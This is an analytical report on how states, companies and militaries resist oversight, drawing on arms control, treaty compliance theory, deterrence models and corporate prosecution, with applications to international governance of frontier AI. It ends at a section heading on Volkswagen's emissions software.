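# Governing states, companies and militaries that resist oversight, with application to advanced AI

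## What resisting oversight means, and how rules are enforced

Clearview AI, an American company, sells facial-recognition software, mainly to police forces, and runs it on a database of billions of photographs gathered from the internet. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €30.5 million and banned the use of its service in the Netherlands, as Fortune's *Facial recognition firm Clearview fined €30.5 million* (2024) reported. The authority also issued four orders to end ongoing violations, according to *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, a notice from the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection regulators. Clearview replied that European data law did not apply to it and called the decision "unenforceable", in a statement that Tech Monitor printed. Regulators in France, Greece and Italy also found the company in breach. The fines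 total nearly €100 million, according to TRT World's *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI*, and noyb, an Austrian privacy group that campaigns against the company, says Clearview has not paid them.

An institution resists oversight when it prevents a rule, or the overseer entitled to apply that rule, from governing what the institution does. The overseer may be a regulator, court, legislature or inspectorate, or, for a treaty, the other states that signed it. States, companies and armed forces all resist oversight, some openly and some in secret. The term "resistance" does not imply wrongdoing. A state that declines to sign a badly drafted treaty is resisting oversight, and so is a company whose objection a court later upholds.

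Resistance takes five forms:

- An institution can refuse to join. The United States signed the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity but had still not ratified it eight years later, as Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, noted.
- It can withdraw, as North Korea tried to do in the 1990s from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, discusses the case.
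- It can cheat in secret. The Soviet Union falsified its whale-catch figures so as to appear to be within its quotas.
- It can weaken the rule or the regulator. Industry pressure and fear of an American backlash helped to move the European Union away from AI safety and towards "competitiveness", in the account of Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*.
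- It can claim an exemption. Clearview is contesting a £7.5 million British fine on the ground that it sells only to foreign law enforcement, and Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reported on the hearing that October. States make the same move when they invoke sovereignty or national security.

Different forms of resistance call for different responses. Inspectors help against secret cheating but are of little use against a state that has openly stayed outside a treaty, where the problem is a lack of leverage. Weakening a rule is the hardest form to detect afterwards, because the conduct the rule used to forbid is no longer a violation.

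### The enforcement chain

In the early years of arms control, negotiators worried mostly about how to detect violations. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought detection was only part of the problem. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection may not deter a violator who does not also fear that the consequences will outweigh the gain. A year later, he restated the point by asking what would happen after detection.

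His question applies to rules of every kind. Enforcement requires a clear rule, detection of the breach, attribution (evidence that ties the breach to a particular party), a decision to act, a penalty that hurts and, finally, a change in conduct. If any step fails, the institution may carry on as before.

Clear rules are rarer than they seem. A ban on nuclear tests is about as clear as a rule gets, since a state either sets off a bomb or does not. The ban on biological weapons permits defensive work but forbids offensive work, and Roberts calls the line between them murky. International law has no central legislature or top court to settle such doubts. *Law for States* (Goldsmith and Levinson, 2009) sets out the standard complaint against international law, in which powerful states often interpret inconvenient rules away.

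Detection fails when violators hide what they do, as with the Soviet whale catches, and also when there is too much to monitor. When Iklé wrote, the United States might have caught a violation by keeping a few advanced instruments pointed at Soviet test sites. By 2001, Roberts observed, arms control covered many countries and many kinds of activity, some of it inside privately owned factories.

Attribution fails when the accuser cannot convince the others whose help it needs. In the "Yellow Rain" affair, the Reagan administration alleged that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but it failed to make the case. Many allies concluded that they could not trust Washington to get its evidence right. Roberts adds that they also had a motive to doubt, because disputing evidence is more convenient than agreeing to punish someone.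 Outsiders therefore find it hard to tell whether such doubts are honest.

Even with good evidence, someone has to decide to act, and the parties to an agreement rarely have the same stake in it. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq. Iklé expected that even the injured party might hold back to protect another policy it valued more. Regulators of companies face cruder pressure. After the European Union fined the social network X €120 million in December 2025, its owner Elon Musk called for the abolition of the EU, according to Anadolu Agency's *Major fines, lawsuits against Big Tech over AI and data practices*, and President Trump has repeatedly called EU fines on American technology firms discriminatory. The European Commission still went on to fine Google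 €890 million.

A fine may have little effect if it goes unpaid. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has levied about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies have paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Some of that gap reflects delay rather than defiance, because a court must confirm each fine before it falls due. The kind of penalty matters as well as the sum. Clearview has not paid its European fines, according to noyb, but it argues in the British case that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

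An institution can also suffer a real penalty and carry on because it values the forbidden activity more. Iklé expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. There is evidence that penalties can change behavior. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, said sanctions were instrumental in getting its leaders to make the decisions Washington wanted. But he was judging a tool his own side had used, and the negotiations also offered North Korea inducements, so it is difficult to say how much the sanctions contributed.

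### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of when penalties deter. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated an offence as a choice like any other: a person commits it when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Call the gain from breaking a rule G, the penalty F, and the probability of suffering the penalty p. An offender who cares only about the average outcome, and is indifferent to risk, expects to end up with G minus p × F. Breaking the rule therefore does not pay when

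p × F > G.

The probability of a penalty, p, is the product of the probabilities at each step in the chain. Suppose that breaking a rule brings a gain of 100. Inspectors notice half of all breaches, they can prove who was responsible in half of those, and the overseer acts on 40 per cent of the proven cases. Then p is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10 per cent, and the penalty must exceed 1,000 to make the breach unprofitable. A fine of 200 would leave the offender with an expected profit of 80, though it may look severe to an overseer who considers only the gain.

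Taking back the gain therefore deters a calculating offender only if detection and punishment are certain. In the same example, the offender keeps the 100 nine times out of ten and breaks even on the tenth, for an average profit of 90. Iklé recognized this problem in arms control, where one possible response to cheating is to restore the military balance that existed before the treaty. He described the cheater's view of that response as "heads you lose, tails we're even", and concluded that a deterrent had to do more than restore the balance.

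Whether an overseer should work on raising the probability of detection or the size of the penalty depends partly on the offender's attitude to risk. Becker showed that equal percentage increases in the two have equal effect on someone indifferent to risk. Someone who likes risk responds more to the probability, and someone who dislikes it responds more to the penalty. Judges have long held that certainty of detection matters more than severity, and early estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States usually supported this view. Those estimates cover crimes such as burglary and car theft, so they are weak evidence about how a defence ministry or a large corporation would react.

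Detection costs money while a fine costs society almost nothing, so in theory it is cheapest to catch few offenders and punish them very heavily. But Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh. Fines on institutions also have a harder limit, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If the chance of a penalty were 1 per cent, the fine in the example would have to exceed 10,000. The formula also treats the institution as a single decision-maker, but the people who decide to break a rule may not be the people who bear the penalty.

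### Who stands above the institution

Every term in the condition presupposes somebody able to impose F, and here companies, militaries and states part ways.

A state can take a company's money, cancel its licences and imprison its managers, using courts and police to enforce these penalties. This power is much weaker outside the state's borders, which is why Clearview, with no establishment in the EU, has been able to resist European decisions. In response, the head of the Dutch data protection authority, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would investigate whether it could hold the company's managers personally liable, Tech Monitor reported.

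A military is part of the state, and its civilian superiors appoint its commanders and approve its budget, so they have more legal control over it than over any private firm. But if it resisted, they would have to coerce the organisation that the state uses to coerce others. They also rely on the military for their own protection and for much of what they know about its activities.

A treaty generally binds only the governments that consented to it, and no higher authority can force them to comply. This is the usual reason for doubting that international law is really law, but Goldsmith and Levinson showed that constitutional law has the same defect. A supreme court has no army to enforce its rulings against a president. They borrow a question from the political theorist Stephen Holmes: "why do people with guns obey people without guns?" In their view, the important distinction is between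 the ordinary law that a state applies to private parties and the law that is supposed to bind the state itself. Levinson (2024) develops this theme at book length in *Law for Leviathan*.

States often obey rules that no higher authority can force on them, so force from above cannot be the whole explanation of why rules work. They keep many agreements because they expect to deal with each other again, reasoning that game theory formalizes. The lack of a higher authority still makes a large practical difference to an overseer. A regulator can usually compel a domestic company in the end, if it has the will and the budget, whereas treaty partners have to make obedience worthwhile for a state or penalize defiance, using only what they themselves control.

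### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance is behaviour that matches a rule, whatever the reason for it. Effectiveness is the change in behaviour that the rule causes, so a high rate of compliance does not show that a rule has any effect. Raustiala insists on this distinction and gives examples of how widely the two can differ.

For most of their history, the whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. Before the Soviet falsifications became known, compliance looked nearly perfect, yet the quotas changed almost nothing. Governments negotiate their own treaties and must consent to the result, so they can comply by agreeing to little. Compliance can also have causes unrelated to a treaty. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its successor states met many environmental commitments perfectly because their factories had stopped producing.

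The opposite case, in which a rule is often broken but still changes behaviour, is just as common. Most drivers on American freeways exceed the speed limit, yet the limit seems to slow them down. In the 1990s Montana replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Most residents drove much as before, but in the first months the share of motorists travelling above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent, many of them visitors from other states. Los Angeles has failed for decades to meet federal air-quality standards, but the number of days a year on which it exceeded the ozone limit fell from as many as 180 in the late 1980s to an estimated total of under 60 in 1999. Raustiala grants that other causes may have contributed, but few people would say that the clean-air law had no effect.

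Judging a rule's effectiveness thus requires a reasoned estimate of what the institution would have done without it. Where possible, the estimate should rest on a comparison like Montana's, in which the rule changed and most other things did not. The same test applies to AI. If a developer promises to publish safety tests that it was going to publish anyway, it will comply in full, but the promise will have had no effect. Wilkinson and colleagues suspect that much recent AI governance has similarly little effect, since most of it stops at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint and may end up recording what governments and companies already do.

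### Frontier AI and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Compute is the processing power used to train or run them. Training compute is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP contains ten trillion trillion operations. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* describes one route to more capable AI as running existing methods with ever more computing power and data. Overseers are interested in compute for this reason, and because the chips that supply it are physical goods they can try to count. Private companies hold most of the leading hardware and models, and Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that corporations, more than states, increasingly control access to both. They also wrote that neither of the leading AI powers, the United States and China,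 was then ready for an enforceable agreement. The United States preferred to shield its industry from regulation, and China could not accept verification that gave outsiders access to a model's confidential weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does.

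## Why institutions refuse rules or break them

The deterrence condition assumes that an institution breaks a rule because it expects to gain. But *On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argued that although governments sometimes break treaties on purpose, most apparent breaches come from vague wording, a lack of money and administrators, or the time that large changes take. An overseer who accepts this view, which political scientists call the managerial school, will try clarification and technical help before punishment. Its critics, the enforcement school, reply that states keep most of their treaties because most require very little of them.

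### Vague rules and missing capacity

Chayes and Chayes argue that officials follow existing rules unless something important has changed, because reconsidering every commitment from scratch would take a lot of resources. A treaty also reflects a state's interests to some degree, since the state helped write it and could have stayed out. And officials generally accept that treaties bind them, so anyone who proposes an open violation has to persuade their colleagues.

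Disputes therefore tend to arise where the wording is open to interpretation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, required each side to put its early-warning radars on the periphery of its territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably still the periphery, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet government said for years that this radar tracked objects in space, but eventually admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar.

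Krasnoyarsk is hard to describe as a misunderstanding, and Chayes and Chayes treat it as an exception. They emphasize that the United States stayed in the treaty throughout, because one radar did not threaten the central bargain that neither side would deploy a missile defence system. They conclude that a treaty needs an acceptable level of compliance, which may be well short of perfect. But the episode also partly supports the enforcement school. Some observers thought that American silence about the earlier radars had encouraged the Soviets to go further, and Washington linked progress on future arms agreements to settling the dispute.

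Capacity matters most when a treaty requires a government to change what other people do. Any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But to cut sulphur emissions, a government needs laws, inspectors and technical staff to control the power companies and drivers that produce them. Rich states have the same difficulty. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, whose governments were presumably as willing and able as any to control such exports.

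The claim that most breaches are innocent is hard to test because, as Chayes and Chayes admit, nobody can measure the general level of compliance. They ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They therefore treat the tendency to comply as a working assumption, which they prefer because it directs attention to remedies that diplomats use. They also cite a survey of two centuries of American foreign relations by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who found only forty interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. That low number has more than one possible explanation.

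### Shallow agreements and deep ones

States avoid treaties they expect to see broken, so a good compliance record without enforcement may show only that they picked easy agreements. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, made this argument against the managerial school with a story about a school district that cuts its orchestras' rehearsals by three-quarters. A school board member attends concerts there and in a rival district that made no such cuts, hears about equally few wrong notes in both, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that her own district's orchestras switched to easier pieces.

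Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, many famous arms treaties were shallow. When the superpowers agreed to keep certain weapons out of space, off the seabed and out of Antarctica, neither had cost-effective plans for major weapons systems there. SALT II, a 1979 agreement on long-range nuclear forces, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

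They also built a model of two countries that would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without a treaty. As the agreed tariff cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. A 5 per cent cut holds if each country can threaten to suspend cooperation for two periods. The deepest cut the model can sustain is about 37 per cent, and that requires a threat to end cooperation permanently. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but in general deeper agreements need heavier penalties.

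Trade law fits this prediction. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members used authorised sanctions only once. When governments negotiated much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made retaliation automatic unless every member objected. This evidence is suggestive, but governments that had become keener on open trade might have wanted both changes anyway.

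Some arms agreements fit less well. The START treaty cut long-range nuclear warheads by about 40 per cent without any formal enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues accept that such deep agreements exist, but question how deep this one was, because the Soviet system that would have built the weapons was disappearing. That may be right, but it is also a convenient way to dismiss an exception. A better reply is that agreements can be enforced in ways their formal clauses don't show. Dai cites the work of Downs and colleagues for the point that the expectation of punishment helped to sustain some US–Soviet agreements that had no enforcement provisions.

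Both schools say the case of oil tankers supports them. The case appears in the version of the article reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2007). From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. New rules in 1978 required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. These were expensive and took up cargo space, yet almost every owner installed them. The managerial school credits transparency, since an inspector can see a tank more easily than a spill in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could now detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine. The new rule raised both the probability and the size of the penalty in the deterrence condition,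 so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

The two schools are best understood as describing different kinds of rule. A state that fails to file a report because it has no staff to write it needs help, and punishment would achieve little. The navies of the 1920s and 1930s, however, were able to measure the tonnage of their ships. The Washington Naval Treaty limited that tonnage, and Japan broke the limits systematically and often in secret, building one cruiser 20 per cent above its announced size. Italy did the same, and two American aircraft carriers came to nearly 36,000 tons under a limit of 33,000. Concealment is one of the better signs that a breach is deliberate. If a limit on frontier AI required states or companies to give up capabilities they badly wanted, the managerial school's evidence offers little assurance that it would hold without penalties.

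### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The enforcement school bases its reasoning on a simple game in which two states agree to restrain themselves. If both keep the agreement, each earns 3 points a round, and if both cheat, each earns 1. A state that cheats while the other complies earns 5, and the other earns nothing. If they play only one round, each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and earn 1 point each instead of 3.

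Repetition can change this, because each state can threaten to stop cooperating if it catches the other. Take the harshest version of the threat, in which cooperation ends for good. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next period relative to the present one, and let k be the number of periods before anyone detects the cheating. Call the payoffs T (temptation, 5), R (reward, 3) and P (punishment, 1). A state that complies earns R in every period. A state that cheats earns T for k periods and P from then on, so the average value of cheating, weighted by δ, is

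(1 − δ^k) × T + δ^k × P.

Complying is at least as good as cheating when R is no smaller than this average, which rearranges to

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With these payoffs the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.50. If the victim notices after one period, cooperation holds for any δ of at least 0.50. The minimum δ rises to 0.71 if noticing takes two periods, 0.84 if it takes four, and 0.92 if it takes eight.

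A low δ can reflect impatience, or doubt that the relationship will last. Suppose each period is a year, and a government values next year at 95 per cent of this one and sees a 10 per cent chance each year that dealings with the other side will end. Its δ is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86. It would keep the agreement if cheating were detected after four years, but not if detection took five. In that case, only faster detection could make it keep the agreement, because the penalty in this example is already as harsh as the game allows.

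### Why lasting agreements are hard to reach

The game leaves out how the two sides settled on terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, adds that stage. In his model, states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the deal they chose. The deal holds under the same condition as above, written for continuous time.

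Suppose the agreement in the example were lopsided, giving one state 4 points a period and the other 2. With detection after four periods, the disadvantaged state would comply only if its δ were at least 0.93, compared with 0.84 under an equal split. A weaker state may still accept such terms because it loses more without an agreement.

Fearon's main finding is that a long future makes agreements easier to enforce but harder to reach. If an agreement will last for decades, slightly better terms are worth a lot, and waiting another year for them is a relatively small loss. In his model both sides hold out, each hoping the other will give in. Suppose the total benefit of an agreement is 1 a year, the two possible deals split it 70–30 or 30–70, and each side loses 0.5 a year without an agreement. If they do not settle at once, the average delay is two and a half years when both discount the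 future at 10 per cent a year, and five years when both discount it at 5 per cent.

Stalled negotiations can therefore mean that both sides take an agreement seriously, but they can also mean that the states expect no deal to be enforceable. Fearon noted that states with that expectation have no reason to bargain in earnest, and may even concede terms they do not intend to keep. So an observer cannot tell from the delay alone whether the obstacle is the terms or the lack of any way to enforce them. Fearon thought his model might explain the early Cold War arms competition better than earlier theories of cooperation did, but he assessed the historical cases only briefly and did not claim to have tested the model systematically.

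### When cheating ends the power to retaliate

So far the victim has always been able to hit back once it finds out. Suppose instead that k periods of hidden cheating give the cheater a lead so large that the other side can no longer hurt it. The cheater then never receives P. Call what it earns in each later period W. The value of cheating becomes

(1 − δ^k) × T + δ^k × W,

which is an average of T and W. T is larger than R by definition. If W is at least as large as R, the average must exceed R for every δ below 1, and no amount of patience will make the state comply. If W is larger than T, patience makes matters worse, because a patient state cares more about the long period of dominance that follows.

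Even an uncertain lead can prevent cooperation. Let q be the probability that cheating produces a decisive advantage before anyone detects it, and let W be 5. Cooperation then requires δ^k to be at least 0.5 / (1 − q). If detection takes four periods, increasing q from 0 to 25 per cent raises the threshold for δ from 0.84 to 0.90. Once q reaches 50 per cent, no δ below 1 is enough. Fearon (1995) made the general point that states may be unable to commit credibly to a bargain they both prefer.

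Cold War arms control mostly avoided this problem. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence in breach of the ABM Treaty, the United States would still have been able to retaliate, and Chayes and Chayes expected it to react with hostility in all areas. American officials in the 1970s accordingly defined adequate verification as the ability to spot a significant evasion in time to respond. That timing is critical for a technology that might confer a decisive lead, because an inspectorate that always finds cheating within three years will be too late if the cheater needs only two.

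This is why claims about decisive AI advantage matter so much for governance. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the US–Chinese competition as a contest for artificial general intelligence or "superintelligence", systems that would give the winner a strategic advantage its rival could not match. If both governments believe the winner would gain such an advantage, whether or not it is true, each has reason to cheat on a limit and to expect the other to cheat, even if both would prefer that neither raced.

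A lead in AI might not be decisive. It might prove temporary, in which case the ordinary formula applies again. A rival with nuclear weapons would also keep some power to retaliate unless AI could neutralise those weapons. The game cannot settle these questions, which depend on technology and military strategy, but it does show that people who predict a decisive advantage cannot also rely on ordinary reciprocity to keep an AI agreement in force.

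### The motives of states, companies and militaries

The points in the game stand for whatever the institution values, and here the three kinds of institution differ.

States care about security, so they are reluctant to accept a limit that a rival might evade. They also guard their sovereignty. A new American administration, for example, rejected the Law of the Sea convention after more than a decade of negotiation. And their leaders answer to domestic interests. Downs and colleagues, in an article reprinted by Simmons and Steinberg, suggested that governments deliberately keep trade penalties moderate. A leader who expects to need a struggling industry's votes or money one day wants penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating, but low enough that he can cheat when he needs that support.

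A company's gain from a breach is mostly profit, so it can weigh the gain directly against a financial penalty, as the tanker owners could. A firm that follows a rule its competitors ignore may lose its market, so it may resist a rule that it would happily accept if everyone had to follow it. For years, fishing states likewise saw little point in making their own fleets obey quotas that others would flout. Companies can also leave. Koonin (2026), in the Hoover Institution paper *Regulating AI Development*, noted that banks submit to supervision because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. He argued that an AI developer has no such ties and could relocate or release its model openly. Moving a company that depends on large data centres would presumably be harder than he implies.

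Armed forces put the mission first and always have a reason for secrecy, which can prevent outsiders from confirming even honest compliance. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space while staying within the ABM Treaty. It set up a legal unit in the Defense Department to review every proposed test. According to Chayes and Chayes, the unit applied its rules conscientiously, but the rules were secret and often depended on design details that the Soviets could not observe. The United States would probably have rejected the same arrangement on the Soviet side. Militaries do sometimes favour limits, however. During the Cold War, Pentagon witnesses repeatedly told Congress that arms treaties helped the US military plan by making Soviet forces more predictable.

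### Does AI restraint run against self-interest?

Koonin argues that states comply with international rules only when compliance requires little sacrifice, and that this rules out a comprehensive treaty on AI development. His main example is climate policy, where governments have signed many agreements and fallen far short of their promises. He thinks the temptation to defect would be stronger with AI, because a state that held back would risk military as well as economic disadvantage, and the risk would grow as AI became more decisive in war. He also expects the burden to fall unevenly, because democracies would comply in public view while authoritarian states with closed research programmes could treat compliance as optional.

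The historical record is somewhat better than this suggests. South Korea and Taiwan ended projects in the 1970s that could have given them material for nuclear weapons, and by 1993 more than 130 states belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with few serious breaches. But South Korea and Taiwan ended their projects under American pressure, and Koonin himself says non-proliferation worked only where the United States and its allies were willing to put pressure on particular states. It is not obvious who could put similar pressure on the United States or China.

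His other argument is that restraint would meet opposition at home. A country that gives up nuclear weapons loses a means of mass destruction, but one that gives up AI development loses better cancer diagnosis, faster drug discovery and higher crop yields, so doctors, farmers and software developers will all object. Koonin grants that many Americans are worried about AI, but he says they object to how companies and governments use it, in hiring or policing for example, and not to the country leading its development. His argument is strongest against a general halt. A cap on the largest new training runs would leave existing medical systems in use, although patients would still miss any improvements the next generation of models might have brought.

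Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the British think tank Chatham House, reached a similar diagnosis. The United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty because it can regulate at home if it chooses. Middle-sized powers hesitate to push for rules because they fear losing access to American or Chinese technology. Many developing countries put access to computing and data ahead of regulation for the same reason. Better summits would not change these incentives.

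They do think a crisis could lead to international agreement. The 1986 Chernobyl accident led to agreement on nuclear safety norms even during the Cold War, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 produced new international rules for banks. Niall Ferguson, in another Hoover paper that Koonin cites, goes further and argues that the dangers of an AI race already justify a rapid US–Chinese détente built on arms control.

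Game theory gives this reply some support. A danger that both sides share lowers P, the payoff when nobody cooperates. If P in the earlier example fell from 1 to −3, the lowest δ that sustains cooperation with detection after four periods would drop from 0.84 to 0.71. In Fearon's model, a costlier stalemate also shortens the bargaining. If both governments came to believe that the winner of an AI race might lose control of its own systems, T, the payoff from cheating while the other side cooperates, would fall too. If T fell below R, the payoff when both cooperate, neither would want to cheat in the first place.

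The precedents are weaker than the theory, however, because rivals facing a shared danger have cooperated mostly when they had to give up little. Chernobyl led states to share information and adopt safety standards, which hardly affected their military strength, and the banking rules did not require any state to give up a strategic lead. The ABM Treaty comes closer, since it limited weapons that both superpowers might have wanted, but when they signed it neither had the technology or the budget to deploy a major system.

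Koonin's own proposals follow the same pattern. He proposes narrow agreements against AI-assisted design of biological or chemical weapons, AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command systems, and lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He thinks such limits could last because the forbidden uses bring few benefits. If he is right about the benefits, states would probably comply, but how much the agreements changed their behaviour would depend on whether any of them had been planning these uses.

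## Fines, prosecutions and weak regulators: enforcement against companies

Companies should be easier to deter than states or armies, because a government can force them to pay, and a firm that cares about profit should respond to a fine roughly as Becker's formula predicts. Yet large firms still break the law often. *Crime and Punishment: Corporate Criminal Prosecution and Corporate Misconduct* (Shirley, 2023) cites an estimate that corporate fraud cost companies about $830 billion in 2021.

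### Why large fines often fail to deter

That estimate comes from Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, who also tried to work out how much fraud goes undiscovered. They used the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to hire new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to scrutinize books they had not approved. From the extra fraud that came to light, Dyck and his co-authors inferred that outsiders ordinarily discover only about a third of fraud. Even if every discovery led to a penalty, the penalty would have to exceed three times the gain to deter fraud.

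The law may not allow a fine large enough to deter a company. In 2018 German prosecutors ordered Volkswagen to pay €1 billion for cheating on emissions tests. Only €5 million of this was punishment, because that was the maximum under German law for the offence. The other €995 million took back the economic benefit Volkswagen had gained. Taking back the gain and adding little more is close to the "tails we're even" response that Iklé thought too weak to deter anyone.

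The manager who decides on a breach may also have different incentives from the shareholders who pay for it. Suppose a breach earns the company 100 and earns the manager who orders it a bonus of 2. If the company faces a 10 per cent chance of a 1,200 fine, it should expect to lose money. The manager may still gain, since the fine falls on shareholders, perhaps years after he has left. A 2019 study by Brandon Garrett and others, which Shirley cites, found that prosecuted companies replaced their chief executives more often in the year of the prosecution, but found no evidence that the chief executives took pay cuts.

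Prosecutors also hold back because a conviction can hurt people who did nothing wrong. Arthur Andersen employed about 28,000 people in the United States when prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice over its work for the energy company Enron. The firm collapsed, and in 2005 the Supreme Court overturned its conviction, too late to help the staff. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted failures that had let Mexican drug cartels launder money, but it avoided conviction by paying $1.9 billion. A few months later the attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks were difficult to prosecute because they were so large that charges might damage the economy.

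The fear that a conviction will put a company out of business may be exaggerated. Gabriel Markoff (2013), whose work Shirley summarises, studied companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had gone out of business because of the conviction. But prosecutors chose which companies to seek convictions against, and they may have spared the ones they expected to collapse.

### How a deferred prosecution works

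American prosecutors have tried to escape this dilemma with the deferred prosecution agreement, a contract that lets a company avoid conviction if it pays and reforms. It usually works as follows:

1. Prosecutors investigate, and the company's lawyers negotiate. Alexander and Lee (2018), in *Non-Prosecution of Corporations*, model such leniency as a way to obtain the company's cooperation.
2. The company admits responsibility in a written statement of facts. It agrees to pay a penalty and to change how it polices itself, for instance by appointing a compliance director or new board members.
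3. Prosecutors file a criminal charge together with the agreement, and a judge puts the case on hold. In the related non-prosecution agreement they normally file no charge, and no judge is involved.
4. A probation period follows, during which the company may have to hire an outside monitor who reports on its conduct.
5. Prosecutors decide whether the company kept its promises. If it did, they drop the charge. If it did not, they can take it to trial and use its own admissions against it.

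The Justice Department therefore both makes the agreement and decides whether the company has broken it, and judges have little power over the terms. Before 2003 the department signed fewer than five such agreements a year, according to Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* (2019). In 2003 Larry Thompson, the deputy attorney general, issued a memo encouraging their use. The number peaked at 101 in 2015, although 75 of those came from one programme for Swiss banks that had helped clients evade tax.

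In 2021 the average agreement recovered about $142 million, against about $11 million for other settlements, according to figures in *DPA Discounts* (Haugh and McCartney, 2024). Prosecutors tend to offer agreements to larger companies, so the gap is weak evidence of which method is harsher. *DPA Discounts* also examined more than ten years of foreign-bribery cases and found that prosecutors consistently discounted the penalties. *Too Big to Jail* (Garrett, 2014) reported that prosecutors charged no employees in about two-thirds of the agreements Garrett studied.

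A deferred prosecution agreement may also be more attractive to a company than it first looks. *An Equilibrium Model of Deferred Prosecution Agreements* (Grenadier and Grenadier, 2024) points out that the agreement gives the company an option to breach it later. At signing, a breach would probably hurt the company much more than compliance, but the company can reconsider if the prosecutors' case weakens. The option is worth most in long agreements where the outcome of a trial is hard to predict.

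### Do the companies offend again?

Public Citizen, a campaign group that favours tougher prosecution, found 38 cases in which the Justice Department brought a new criminal action against a company that had already signed an agreement. The department punished only seven for the breach, and just three of those (UBS, Barclays and Aibel Group) faced full prosecution, according to Progressive Charlestown's *Sweet Deals for Corporate Wrongdoers* (2019). These figures show that prosecutors rarely carry out the threat of prosecution on which the agreements depend. There is no comparison group, so we cannot tell from them whether convictions would have worked better.

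Shirley collected 212 settlements by American listed companies from 2001 to 2018, some through guilty pleas and the rest through deferred or non-prosecution agreements. Twenty-two companies had more than one settlement, and JPMorgan had four. After a first agreement, companies were less likely to face another federal prosecution, but she found no similar drop after guilty pleas. However, the companies with agreements later committed more regulatory violations.

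The two results are hard to reconcile if the agreements reform companies. The agreements may prevent serious crimes but not minor ones. Or prosecutors who have spared a company once may be reluctant to charge it again, in which case fewer prosecutions would not mean less crime. Shirley's data on regulatory violations also lack the date of the misconduct, so she assumed that it took place two years before each case closed. She claims only associations, because prosecutors do not publish their reasons for choosing one kind of settlement over the other.

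*Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) examined 193 agreements with listed companies from 2001 to 2019, a third of which required a monitor. While the monitor was on site, those companies committed 18 to 25 per cent fewer violations than companies with agreements but no monitor. After the monitor left, violations returned to their previous level. The paper also tested whether regulators had relaxed their own scrutiny while a monitor was present, and found no fall in environmental inspections.

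Monitors therefore seem to work for as long as they stay, as the deterrence condition would predict if their presence raises the chance of detection. But managers have reason to want them gone. Gallo and colleagues put the direct cost at about 2 per cent of net income and also found a lasting drop in patents at companies under a monitor.

### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

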